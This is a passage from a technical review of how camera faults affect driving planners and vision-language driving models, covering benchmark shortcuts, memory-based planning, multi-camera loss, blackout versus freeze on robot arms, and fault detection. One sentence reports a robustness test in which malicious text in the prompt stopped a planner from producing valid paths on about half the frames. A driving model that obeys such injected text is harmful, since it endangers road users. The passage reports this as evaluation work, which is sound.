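so a plan that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is. NAVSIM's designers also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. In the first version, NAVSIMv1, a simple network with only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, and the recorded human driver scores 94.8. NAVSIMv2 adds a second round of plans from artificially rendered viewpoints, with traffic that reacts to the car. In neither version does the planner receive an image of the place its own plan has led to.

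Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 routes in CARLA, five for each of 44 situations such as a vehicle cutting in. Its driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

### Driving from memory

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) asked in *Driving on Memory* how much of a score on these benchmarks depends on the current traffic. They started with DrivoR, a planner whose image network turns the camera images from one moment into 64 tokens, lists of numbers that summarise the scene. One part of the planner uses the ego status and the tokens to propose 64 paths. Another part scores the paths, and the planner returns the highest-scoring one.

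In a version called MemoryDrivoR, the image network processes the training drives in advance, and its tokens are stored with the car's position and heading at each moment. During a test, MemoryDrivoR receives no current images and instead retrieves up to ten stored moments within 20 metres of the car, at most one from each earlier drive. A small added network compresses the 64 tokens from each old viewpoint to eight, taking into account where that viewpoint lies relative to the car. The planner then uses these tokens in place of current ones.

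Most of the memories on NAVSIM come from drives several weeks before or after the test drive. They can contain the road layout, a crosswalk or how busy a place tends to be, but not a car braking ahead during the test drive.

| Test | With cameras | Without cameras | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
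| Bench2Drive, success rate (%) | 30.5 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 65.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, added vehicles | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |

On NAVSIMv1, DrivoR scored 20.8 points lower without cameras than with them, and memory recovered 18.2 of those points. It scored 89.8 with a single memory and 86.6 with a detailed map in place of the memories. The images therefore raise this score mostly by providing information about the place, which hardly changes from week to week.

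Ego status supplies some of the rest. NAVSIM takes it from the human driver's recording, so if the driver has begun to brake for a red light, the input already includes the deceleration. In most of the scenes Löwens et al. examined where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, its input showed this kind of braking. The remembered crosswalk was then a cue to keep braking. Continuing what the driver has started is often correct over only four seconds.

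Cautious driving also helped, because a slower car meets fewer other road users in four seconds. MemoryDrivoR slowed down most where traffic was usually dense. It scored 98.3 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 99.0 for DrivoR with cameras. The gap in progress was larger, with MemoryDrivoR scoring 86.0 and DrivoR 90.0.

Bench2Drive removes most of these advantages. Every route starts with the car standing still, so the initial ego status contains no hint, and the routes that MemoryDrivoR completed took 79 seconds on average. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, including all five on which a vehicle merges from a motorway on-ramp, where always slowing down before the merge was enough. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, its driving score was 28.2, compared with 64.5 for DrivoR with cameras.

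RealEngine, a simulator with photorealistic images, gives the most direct comparison because it runs the same 14 NAVSIM scenes in both open and closed loop. Driving from memory scored as well as driving with cameras in open loop but 16 points lower in closed loop, even though the closed-loop test didn't last longer. In closed loop, the ego status after the first planning step came from the model's own driving instead of the human driver's.

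In 21 further tests with added vehicles, MemoryDrivoR did worse than DrivoR did without images. This is probably because a planner that knows the road drives on more readily, and the added vehicles are not in MemoryDrivoR's memory. Its progress score on NAVSIMv1 was 86.0, compared with 62.8 for DrivoR without images. With so few tests, the ranking of the two is uncertain.

However, a long closed-loop test is not enough by itself to show that a model uses its cameras. On HUGSIM, another photorealistic simulator, drives lasted up to 56 seconds, yet the scores were 36.4 with cameras, 32.2 with memory and 29.1 with neither. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the gaps are small because HUGSIM's 87 nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

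### Why memory is not a test of camera failure

These results do not mean that a car could lose its cameras and carry on from memory. Before the tests, the group trained the planner further on memory tokens, for five passes through the data on NAVSIM and twenty on Bench2Drive. They also supplied the car's position. A car whose cameras go black in mid-drive has a planner trained on current images, and that planner suddenly receives tokens computed from black ones. (Another system, PriorEye, adds images from earlier drives to a planner's inputs as an aid.)

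The results show what information is sufficient for a high score, but a particular model may use more than that, so they don't show that DrivoR itself ignores traffic when it has cameras. Li's group instead tested what a trained model uses by blanking its images.

The scores without cameras are also hard to interpret. Löwens and colleagues removed the image tokens and skipped the planner layers that normally process them, leaving only the ego status. They do not say whether they then retrained the planner. Their list of training runs has no entry for this version, but it also omits the version with a map, which must have been trained. If they did retrain, the score of 72.9 shows how well a planner can do when it is trained to rely on ego status alone. If they did not, the score is closer to the effect of suddenly losing the cameras when the software detects the fault and bypasses the image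 layers. A black image that passes through the whole network could lower the score further.

On Bench2Drive, the group also helped the models without current images by making them choose paths by predicted progress alone. With normal path scoring, these models often chose to stay still, so the car never set off. The change raised the driving score from 0.5 to 11.6 without images and from 26.6 to 34.7 with memory. DrivoR with cameras kept its normal path scoring because the change did not improve its results. Staying still is arguably the right response when a car has no view of the road, but the driving score gives almost no credit for it.

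### Plausible answers to a black picture

Some driving systems use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these answers depend on the image. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving scenes. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 models on it, using clean images, images damaged in 15 different ways, and completely black images.

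Another language model graded answers to the open-ended questions out of 100. With black images, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o still scored 49.1 on predicting what other road users would do, down from 51.3, and 73.2 on planning, down from 75.8. Its answers were sensible advice that would suit almost any street.

Lenient grading could explain part of this, but multiple-choice questions gave a similar result for some models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about how an object in the scene is moving. Guessing among the three options would give about 33 per cent.

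| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

A model can do better than chance without seeing the image because the questions contain clues. They name the camera and the object's position in its picture, and an object near the middle of the front view is usually going straight ahead. In the data behind DriveBench, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but the clues in the wording remained.

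GPT-4o also lost little on the questions about the car's own behaviour, falling from 25.5 to 24.0 per cent. Those questions had four options, so its score with clean images was already about what guessing would give, and damaging the images could hardly lower it. The large drops for Phi-3 and the bigger Qwen2-VL are better evidence that those models were using the images than that they were fragile. People answered 93.3 per cent of the movement questions correctly with clean images, and their accuracy also fell considerably when the images were damaged.

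DriveBench tests how vision-language models (VLMs) answer questions, not how they control a car. Ego status, such as the car's speed, can also mislead these models. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), VLMs had to judge the car's speed from images, with a suggested speed in the text. A correct suggestion helped every model, while a false one pushed performance below a random reference level. The models followed the suggested speed without reliably checking it against the images.

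### When the benchmark does the steering

Two studies from late 2026 found that even closed-loop scores need checking. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined how Bench2Drive turns a model's planned path into steering. The benchmark's default controller computes two steering angles, one towards a point about four metres along the model's path and one towards the next point on the set route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, the route angle replaced the model's own steering in more than half of all frames.

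The group switched off the replacement and repeated a standard selection of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it succeeded on none of the routes, down from three. VAD's score hardly changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. For comparison, a car that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres a second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's loss is large, and a car that uses no sensors should not score within five points of two camera-based planners.

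A blackout test could therefore give a misleading result. Suppose black images make a model plan a sharp left turn on a straight road. The route point lies straight ahead, so its angle is smaller than that of the planned turn, and the controller follows it and drives straight. The test then records that the model held its lane without a camera, although the model had planned to leave the road.

Bench2Drive's comfort score has a related problem, because it favors cars that stand still. The score is calculated over one-second segments of the drive, and a stationary car passes in every segment. Across eight models, the score correlated with time spent stationary at 0.97. This may be why DrivoR scored 86.9 for comfort without images and only 36.5 with them.

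Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six published models on 269 turns at junctions in three photorealistic simulators, with undamaged cameras. They had also tested four of the models on NAVSIM, where 86 to 95 per cent of the models' plans for turns succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same four models passed only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even under a more lenient rule. A replay of the human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent.

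These failures don't show up in NAVSIM because each plan starts on or near the human driver's path. In closed loop, the model has to detect and correct the heading error when the car turns slightly too little. When Gao's group rotated the car by 4 degrees at the start of junction turns that it normally completed, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns, each on only one side. The group also tested failed turns, rotating each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3.

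A model can use its camera image and still correct too weakly, so these failures do not show that the models ignore their cameras. They do make turns hard to use in fault tests, because a model that fails most turns with a clean camera has few successes that mud on the lens could turn into failures. On one simulator, most of the models passed 23 to 41 per cent of the turns from some starting positions but failed the same turns from others, so a single clean run and a single faulty run could easily differ by chance.

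### Controls for a camera-fault test

A test that compares only clean and faulty images cannot separate robustness from disuse. The following additional conditions would help:

| Condition | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Same model, black images throughout | How much this model's score depends on its images |
| Separate model trained on ego status alone | How far the benchmark can be passed without images |
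| Constant speed, steering towards the route points | How much the route and the controller contribute |
| Same model, images from a different scene | Whether the content of the images matters |
| Same model, clean images, false speed | How much the model relies on the speed input |

The condition with images from a different scene matters because an empty input and a misleading one can have different effects. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026) reports such a test on a planner that combines the car's camera with a roadside camera. With the correct roadside view, the planned endpoint was off by an average of 4.91 metres. The error rose to 5.78 metres when the testers removed that view, but only to 5.09 with a blank image and 4.98 with a view of another scene. Testing only the removal would have made the roadside camera look important, but the planner was almost as accurate with the wrong scene. The wrong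 scene still moved the planned positions by an average of 0.73 metres, so the planner was responding to the image without gaining much accuracy from it. Testers should therefore record changes in the model's output as well as in its score.

In closed-loop tests, the controller should not replace the model's steering, and the speed input should come from the simulated car, not a recording. The routes should include bends and vehicles whose position the model could not guess from the map. Each turn needs several starting positions. Models that generate text or paths partly at random should also use the same random seed in the clean and altered runs. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests reactions to hazards edited into the scene, takes this precaution.

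With these controls, a tester can compare a fault with the complete loss of the image:

R = (S_fault − S_blind) / (S_clean − S_blind),

where S_clean and S_fault are the scores with clean and faulty images, and S_blind is the best score that a model reaches without any. R is the share of the camera's contribution that survives the fault. Take DrivoR on NAVSIMv1, with 93.7 for S_clean and 72.9 for S_blind, and suppose that mud lowered its score to 83.3. It would keep 89 per cent of its score but only half of what the camera had added. A negative R would mean that the faulty image did more harm than having none. If S_clean is barely above S_blind, R is mostly noise, and the benchmark is unsuitable for testing camera faults, however small the drop.

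## How do camera faults affect current multi-camera and language-based driving models?

DAVE-2 has one camera, so a blackout removes its whole view of the road. Most current planners use several cameras, often six, so if one fails, the others still work. How much the remaining images help depends on which camera failed and how the model combines the views.

### From six images to one scene

UniAD and VAD combine their cameras in a bird's-eye view, a grid laid over the ground around the car. Engineers measure each camera's position and angle in advance, so the software can calculate where a given patch of ground appears in each image. In simplified form, without the learned weights, grid cell q receives

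B(q) = (1/|V(q)|) Σ Fᵢ(pᵢ(q)), summed over the cameras i in V(q).

V(q) is the set of cameras that have the cell in view, pᵢ(q) is the cell's position in image i, and Fᵢ is the list of features that the network extracts from that image.

Most grid cells are in view of only one camera. If that camera goes black, the network fills those cells with features computed from a black image. Where two views overlap, the network mixes good features from the working camera with useless ones from the dead camera, unless the software removes the dead camera from V(q). Both planners also carry information over from earlier grids, so a vehicle detected just before the failure may stay in the grid for a while.

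Many language-based models have no such geometric step. They process image tokens and text in one sequence. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which the winning team in the driving track joined its six images in a fixed order. The model then has to learn which part of the sequence belongs to which direction, and a black image still contributes tokens.

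The nuScenes car shows why it matters which camera fails. Its front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, and the rear camera covers 110 degrees. Treating all six as if they sat at one point gives these gaps:

| Lost camera | Directions that no camera covers | What may go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 40° straight ahead | The lane ahead, the next vehicle, traffic lights |
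| Front left or front right | 40°, starting 35° from straight ahead | Traffic from a side road |
| Rear left or rear right | 35°, starting directly to the side | A vehicle alongside |
| Rear | 70° | Traffic approaching from behind |

The front and rear-side gaps are similar in size but affect steering very differently. Without the front camera, the two neighbouring cameras still show the edges of a 3.3-metre lane, but only up to about 4.5 metres ahead (1.65 / tan 20°). At 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in a third of a second. It could detect drift but would get almost no warning of a bend. Losing the rear camera matters mainly in lane changes.

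### Removing cameras from a planner

Few published experiments seem to remove one named camera from an end-to-end planner and report a planning or driving score. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 1,085 closed-loop runs in CARLA with planners including UniAD, VAD and the language-based SimLingo. Its conditions include occlusion and frame drops from the Bench2Drive-Robust test suite. Tests of these faults are relevant here, but they don't measure the effect of losing one whole view for the rest of a drive.

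In an open-loop test, Li and colleagues removed all of VAD's cameras. The version of VAD that receives ego status planned only slightly worse, as their blank-image test would suggest. A version without ego status planned much worse, with larger position errors and more collisions. Anyone testing the loss of a single camera would therefore need to report whether the planner receives ego status.

The test location matters too. On NAVSIM, also in open loop, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* reports that a network given only ego status scores 78.9 points in Las Vegas but 52.9 in Singapore. A planner that lost its front camera could probably keep a much higher score in Las Vegas than in Singapore.

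Adding views is another way to estimate what a camera contributes. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) presents a planner trained on a single 75-degree view. On tests based on scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a 150-degree view stitched from three cameras raised its pass rate from 15.4 to 19.1 per cent. The planner was not trained on the wide view, so the gain may understate the value of the side cameras. The result also can't show how a planner trained with all three cameras would behave if one failed, because that planner may have learned to depend on the lost camera.

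*Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) tested question answering with every camera view removed except the front. On questions that link several views, one large model, InternVL3-78B, fell from 91.1 to 40.5. Several models still scored above 95 on planning questions. The paper attributes these high scores to general assumptions about driving, but the front view may also contain most of what the planning questions require. Removing the front view and keeping the other five would help distinguish the two explanations.

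A closed-loop test on a robot comes closer to a real single-camera failure. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes simulated runs in which one randomly chosen depth camera shut off partway through. The robot reached its goal in 74 per cent of runs when it had started with two cameras, 85 per cent with three and 92 per cent with four. However, the software marked the lost pixels as missing, and a driving planner that receives an ordinary black image gets no such marker. A car also has less room than a slow robot to turn and look again with another camera.

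### Damage to every camera at once

Most tests of current planners corrupt the images from all cameras at once. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur to nuScenes recordings, each at three strengths. Their open-loop test covers 5,689 frames and compares UniAD and VAD with planners built on vision-language models.

The table gives the average position error over three seconds and the share of plans that would hit something.

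| Planner | Error, clean | Error, blurred | Collisions, clean | Collisions, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 1.18 m | 0.13% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.96 m | 0.22% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.77 m | 0.29% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.53 m | 0.18% | 0.22% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with LiDAR and radar | 0.39 m | 0.40 m | 0.14% | 0.16% |

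The figures support a weaker claim than Liao and colleagues' conclusion that the language-based planners are more robust to damaged sensors. UniAD's collision rate rose ninefold under blur, but 0.13 per cent of 5,689 frames is only about seven. OpenEMMA's results hardly changed, yet even with clean images its planned paths had more collisions than VAD's did under four of the six kinds of damage.

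OpenEMMA's performance may also drop little when its image gets worse, because it receives five seconds of past speeds and path curvatures along with a single front image. DriveVLM receives two seconds of past positions. These histories come from the undamaged recording. Liao and colleagues did not include versions of the planners without images, so their results cannot be used to calculate how much of the camera's contribution remained after the images were degraded.

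The results for darkness suggest that extra sensors can't always make up for degraded camera images. The group corrupted both the images and the LiDAR data for the other five kinds of damage, but left the LiDAR data clean for darkness, which doesn't affect it. Yet darkness was the worst condition for the planner with LiDAR and radar. Its error rose from 0.39 to 0.57 metres, but stayed at 0.42 metres or less with every other kind of damage. The darkness may simply have been severe.

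Language-based planners can also fail in a way that UniAD can't, by producing text that does not contain a valid path. Ordinary averages leave such frames out. To count them, Liao and colleagues multiply the ratio of damaged to clean error by

1 + (invalid outputs / all outputs).

In a separate test with malicious text in the prompt, the planner with LiDAR and radar gave no valid path for 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. The average error over the remaining frames was 0.40 metres, almost the same as without the attack. The penalty raises the ratio by about half, which still seems mild given that the planner failed on about half the frames.

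### When the explanation changes

Some language-based planners give a reason for each plan. If a damaged image changes the reason, the plan may have changed too, so a person or program could use the changed text as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this idea in open loop on Alpamayo R1, a vision-language model that also outputs actions or a path (a vision-language-action model, or VLA). Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which developed the model.

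Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters, takes the car's recent movement and images from several cameras, and returns a short explanation and 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 seconds. The test used 1,996 recorded scenes and eight kinds of image damage, each applied to every camera. Noise strength, σ, is measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. For each scene, the researchers ran the model on clean and damaged images with the same random seed.

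| Damage | Average error from the human's path | Explanation changed | Plan deviated by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
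| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

An explanation counted as changed if even one word differed, but most changes altered the meaning. In one example, the model explained from clean input that it should keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. With damaged input, it explained just as confidently that it should continue in the lane because nothing needed attention.

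The last column needs care because it measures the distance between two plans, not the distance from the correct path. Its formula is

D = √(Σ ‖pₜ − p′ₜ‖²), summed over the 64 waypoints,

where pₜ and p′ₜ are the waypoints planned from clean and damaged images. If every waypoint moves by the same distance d, then D is 8d, so a deviation of 5 metres means about 0.6 metres per waypoint. If the two plans drift apart steadily, they are about 1.1 metres apart at the end. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe deviations above 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, which does not follow from their formula. The difference can also lie along the road, when one plan is merely slower.

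The averages in the table support this more modest interpretation. With the strongest noise, the plans from clean and damaged input were on average 2.00 and 2.30 metres from the human's path, so they were at most 4.30 metres apart on average.

With that correction, the link between text and plan remains clear. The average deviation D was 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 metres per waypoint, when it changed. Across the eight kinds of damage, the share of changed explanations correlated with the average deviation at 0.99. This is weak evidence about single scenes, since stronger damage tends to change both. Scene by scene, the correlation was 0.53, so the change in text accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in D.

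A changed explanation worked best as an alarm for deviations above 5 metres when the damage was mild. With noise of σ = 10, it caught 78.7 per cent of these deviations and gave a false alarm in 4.1 per cent of the other scenes. With σ = 70, about 1,409 of the 1,996 plans deviated by more than 5 metres. The alarm caught 63.3 per cent of them and missed some 517, where the explanation did not change. Nearly 85 per cent of the alarms at σ = 70 were correct, but random alarms would have been correct 70.6 per cent of the time.

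These results do not show that a changed explanation predicts a worse plan. Darkening the images changed 39 per cent of explanations and moved just over half of the plans by more than 5 metres, yet the average distance from the human driver's path rose by only 0.05 metres. Some plans must have moved closer to that path while others moved away. A slower plan in fog may be an improvement. The alarm also compares the damaged image with a clean copy of the same scene, which a car on the road does not have.

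Priyadershi and Frtunikj also limited the model to a single text token, so it planned without giving a reason. Its error rose in every condition, by 0.30 metres both with clean images and with the strongest noise. Writing an explanation therefore seems to help planning in general rather than protect it from camera damage. Part of the difference may arise because the model had learned to write an explanation before planning.

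Filtering the damaged images did not help much either. Six standard filters reduced the average deviation by 0.3 to 0.7 metres, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. The filters appeared to help where the deviation was large and hurt where it was small. That pattern is suspect because scenes chosen for an unusually large deviation tend to have a smaller one on a second run, regardless of the filter.

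### Accuracy and confidence in answers

Some question-answering tests also measure how confident a model is. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. One was Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo R1. The researchers used it only to answer questions, so the results don't directly measure how these conditions affect its planned paths.

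The simulated lens occlusion is mild. It blurs the image inside two to four randomly placed ellipses, which leaves colours and large shapes partly visible, whereas opaque mud would hide more.

On questions from French driving-theory tests, no kind of damage changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy changed more on questions about objects, numbers and directions in nuScenes scenes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,117 of these questions. "Enhanced" refers to Visual Evidence Augmentation, a method that uses the model's attention to emphasise relevant parts of the image while it answers. The enhanced figures combine the accuracy and the change that Mammen and colleagues report.

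| Model | Clean | Glare | Lens occlusion | Clean, enhanced | Lens occlusion, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 43.6 | 58.0 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 | 37.2 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 36.4 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 36.6 | 37.7 |

Lens occlusion lowered Alpamayo-1.5's score by 6.4 points, the largest drop of any model. It also had the highest score with clean images, and even with occluded lenses it answered more questions correctly than three of the other models did with clean images.

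Enhancement raised Alpamayo's accuracy by about 8 points with or without the occlusion. Accuracy was still 5.9 points lower on occluded images than on clean ones, so the method improved the answers in general but recovered almost none of the accuracy lost to occlusion. On another set of questions, about distances and headings over time, it lowered Alpamayo's accuracy in every condition. It usually added less than a second per answer, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in even half a second.

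Under glare, Qwen3.5's expected calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. This measure groups a model's answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The model's accuracy fell from 42 per cent with clean images to 30 per cent with glare. If it was overconfident in every group, its average confidence barely changed, from 92 to 93 per cent. In that case, a car that slowed down only when the model reported low confidence would not have reacted to the glare.

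Confidence can also be wrong on average and still be useful, if it is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Mammen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50. Lens occlusion raised Alpamayo's AUROC from 51.7 to 60.5 even as its accuracy fell. DriveFusionQA's accuracy rose slightly, but its AUROC fell from 61.6 to 59.3. Confidence therefore has to be tested separately from accuracy. Enhancement that improved accuracy didn't always improve confidence either, since Alpamayo's confidence became less reliable on the driving-theory questions.

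The RoboSense competition, whose driving track builds on DriveBench, shows how much engineering can improve such scores. In its second phase, the untuned model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30.8 and 31.3 out of 100 on two sets of planning questions, while the winning team scored 50.0 and 49.3. The winning team also answered every question about image corruption correctly, so recognising damage was evidently much easier than answering planning questions. Kong and colleagues rank the teams but do not compare each model on matched clean and damaged images, so these scores don't measure how much the damage lowered performance.

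### Blackout and freeze on robot arms

The best recent controlled comparison of a black image with a frozen one comes from robot arms. *Blackout vs. Freeze* tests two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, in closed loop, mostly in simulation. Each arm had a scene camera that showed the whole workspace and a wrist camera close to the gripper, and only one failed at a time. The researchers trained two versions of each model, one with proprioception and one without. Proprioception here means the positions of the arm and gripper, given as numbers, and is roughly an arm's equivalent of ego status. The results below are for the versions with proprioception unless stated otherwise.

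The table shows results for faults that began at the start of the task, with 150 attempts per entry. "Too fast" is the share of attempts in which a joint exceeded its speed limit.

| Camera and fault | π0.5: success | π0.5: too fast | GR00T: success | GR00T: too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene, blackout | 23.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Scene, freeze | 2.7% | 85.3% | 7.3% | 60.0% |
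| Wrist, blackout | 21.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Wrist, freeze | 0.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |

GR00T almost always failed when its wrist camera image was black or frozen, but success rates don't show how much the two faults differed. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 82 per cent of attempts with a frozen image, compared with 3.3 per cent with a black one. With π0.5, a frozen wrist image also led the robot to disturb other objects in 42.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 5.3 per cent for a black one.

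A black image could change the direction of movement at once. With a frozen wrist image, the commands pointed in almost exactly the normal direction for the first second, but by 2.5 to 4 seconds they had almost nothing in common with normal commands. The frozen image presumably kept showing a gripper that had not yet reached its target, so the policy kept moving it.

Dropped objects followed a different pattern. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, blackout caused more drops than freeze, but the numbers were small (6 against 3 for π0.5 and 10 against 6 for GR00T, out of 150 attempts each). When the scene camera failed, freeze caused more. The evidence is stronger for versions without proprioception, which dropped the object in 28.7 and 42.7 per cent of attempts after a wrist blackout. Without a view of the gripper or a reading of its position, the policy had little information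 about whether it was holding anything.

On a real arm, π0.5 completed all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the scene camera's image was black, and five when it was frozen. In two of those nine, the arm touched something it should not have. π0.5 failed every trial with a faulty wrist camera. The real arm did not consistently come closer to its joint limits with a frozen camera image, so that part of the simulated result remains unconfirmed.

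The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to include some black images in training, which raised π0.5's success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent. In a version without proprioception, similar training for the wrist camera reduced excessive joint speeds when that camera froze but increased unwanted contact. The second remedy replaced the faulty camera's features with their average over normal training images. With a black scene camera, this raised success from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent. The share of attempts that disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent, as a policy that does more with poor information has more opportunities to hit something.

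### What may carry over to cars

A frozen camera image probably has a delayed effect in driving too, because the effect depends only on the image growing older while the vehicle moves. A car with a frozen front image may drive normally at first, as in the bend where holding the steering command worked better than straight wheels. But it may have much less time than a robot arm before the old image becomes dangerous.

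The apparently mild effect of a blackout is less likely to carry over to driving. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5's movement commands shrank by about a quarter, and a robot arm that moves less is usually safer. But a car given small steering commands keeps rolling at its current speed and may need a large command to stay on the road.

The arm tests also suggest that overlapping cameras may not work well as backups. When the researchers made objects invisible to the wrist camera alone, the success rate fell to between 0 and 2.7 per cent, even though the scene camera still showed them. A driving planner trained with a working front camera may likewise make poor use of its side views when the front camera fails. The overlap between cameras on the nuScenes car would then provide less backup than its geometry suggests.

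Neither *Lost in Fog* nor *RoboDriveVLM* tests a black or frozen image from a single camera, and neither lets the plan made from corrupted inputs move the car. A driving version of the arm experiment would black out and freeze each camera in turn, in closed loop, and record braking, sideways acceleration and distances to other road users along with the score. Lane changes would be a revealing case because a rear camera that freezes while the next lane is empty will keep showing an empty lane after another car has moved into it.

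## Can a car tell that its camera is failing?

Software can detect a frozen image only by comparing it with something else, such as the previous image or the wheel speed. Other camera faults range from very easy to detect, like a missing image, to very hard, like a thin film of dirt that changes the steering without completely hiding anything.

### Missing, black and frozen images

At 30 images a second, a new image should arrive every 33 milliseconds. A program that runs separately from the camera can compare the newest image's timestamp with the current time and raise an alarm if the gap exceeds, say, 100 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. This check misses old images with new timestamps. If the computer stamps each image on arrival, an image delayed inside the camera for 200 milliseconds passes as new. A counter that the camera advances with every exposure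 is more reliable, because a copied image keeps its original number.

A black image has low average brightness and almost no variation between pixels. Testing for exact zeros isn't enough, because a covered camera still produces some electronic noise, and automatic exposure amplifies it. The program therefore needs a threshold, which night driving makes hard to choose. Street lamps and headlights keep most night images well above it, but an unlit country road may come close. The camera's exposure setting helps, because if the image is still dark at noon with the camera at its longest exposure, something is probably covering the lens. These checks don't detect a frozen image or mud on part of the view.

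To detect a freeze, software can measure how much the image changes from one frame to the next,

dₜ = (1/N) Σ |Iₜ(p) − Iₜ₋₁(p)|,

where Iₜ(p) is the brightness of pixel p in frame t and N is the number of pixels. If the wheels are turning and dₜ stays near zero for several frames, the camera has probably frozen. On an empty road in thick fog, however, a working camera's images may also hardly change.

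Looking for exact copies gives fewer false alarms, again because of noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale and is independent between pixels. In two successive images of an unchanging scene, a given pixel has the same value about 14 per cent of the time, and ten chosen pixels all match about three times in a billion. An exact copy is therefore strong evidence of a freeze, even when the car is parked. The evidence is weaker with cameras that smooth away noise, and in areas that are completely black or white. The check fails if a faulty program replays a loop of several old images, or if software adds a changing element, such as a clock, to the frozen image.

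### Mud on part of the lens

Because mud stays in the same place in the image, software can detect it by measuring how much each pixel has varied over the last few seconds of driving. If m is the transparency of the dirt, as in the occlusion formula, the variance of a dirty pixel is m² times what it would be on a clean lens, because the dirt adds no variation. Dirt with m = 0.25 cuts the variance to a sixteenth, which is easy to detect. A thin haze with m = 0.8 leaves 64 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of scenery. Clear sky and the car's bonnet also vary little, so the software has to allow for them. It also needs time to collect images, so it can't react in the first moments after a splash.

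A neural network can instead look for blocked regions in a single image. Bajpayee describes one such network, NVIDIA's ClearSightNet, in *DRIVE Labs*. The description comes from the vendor and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

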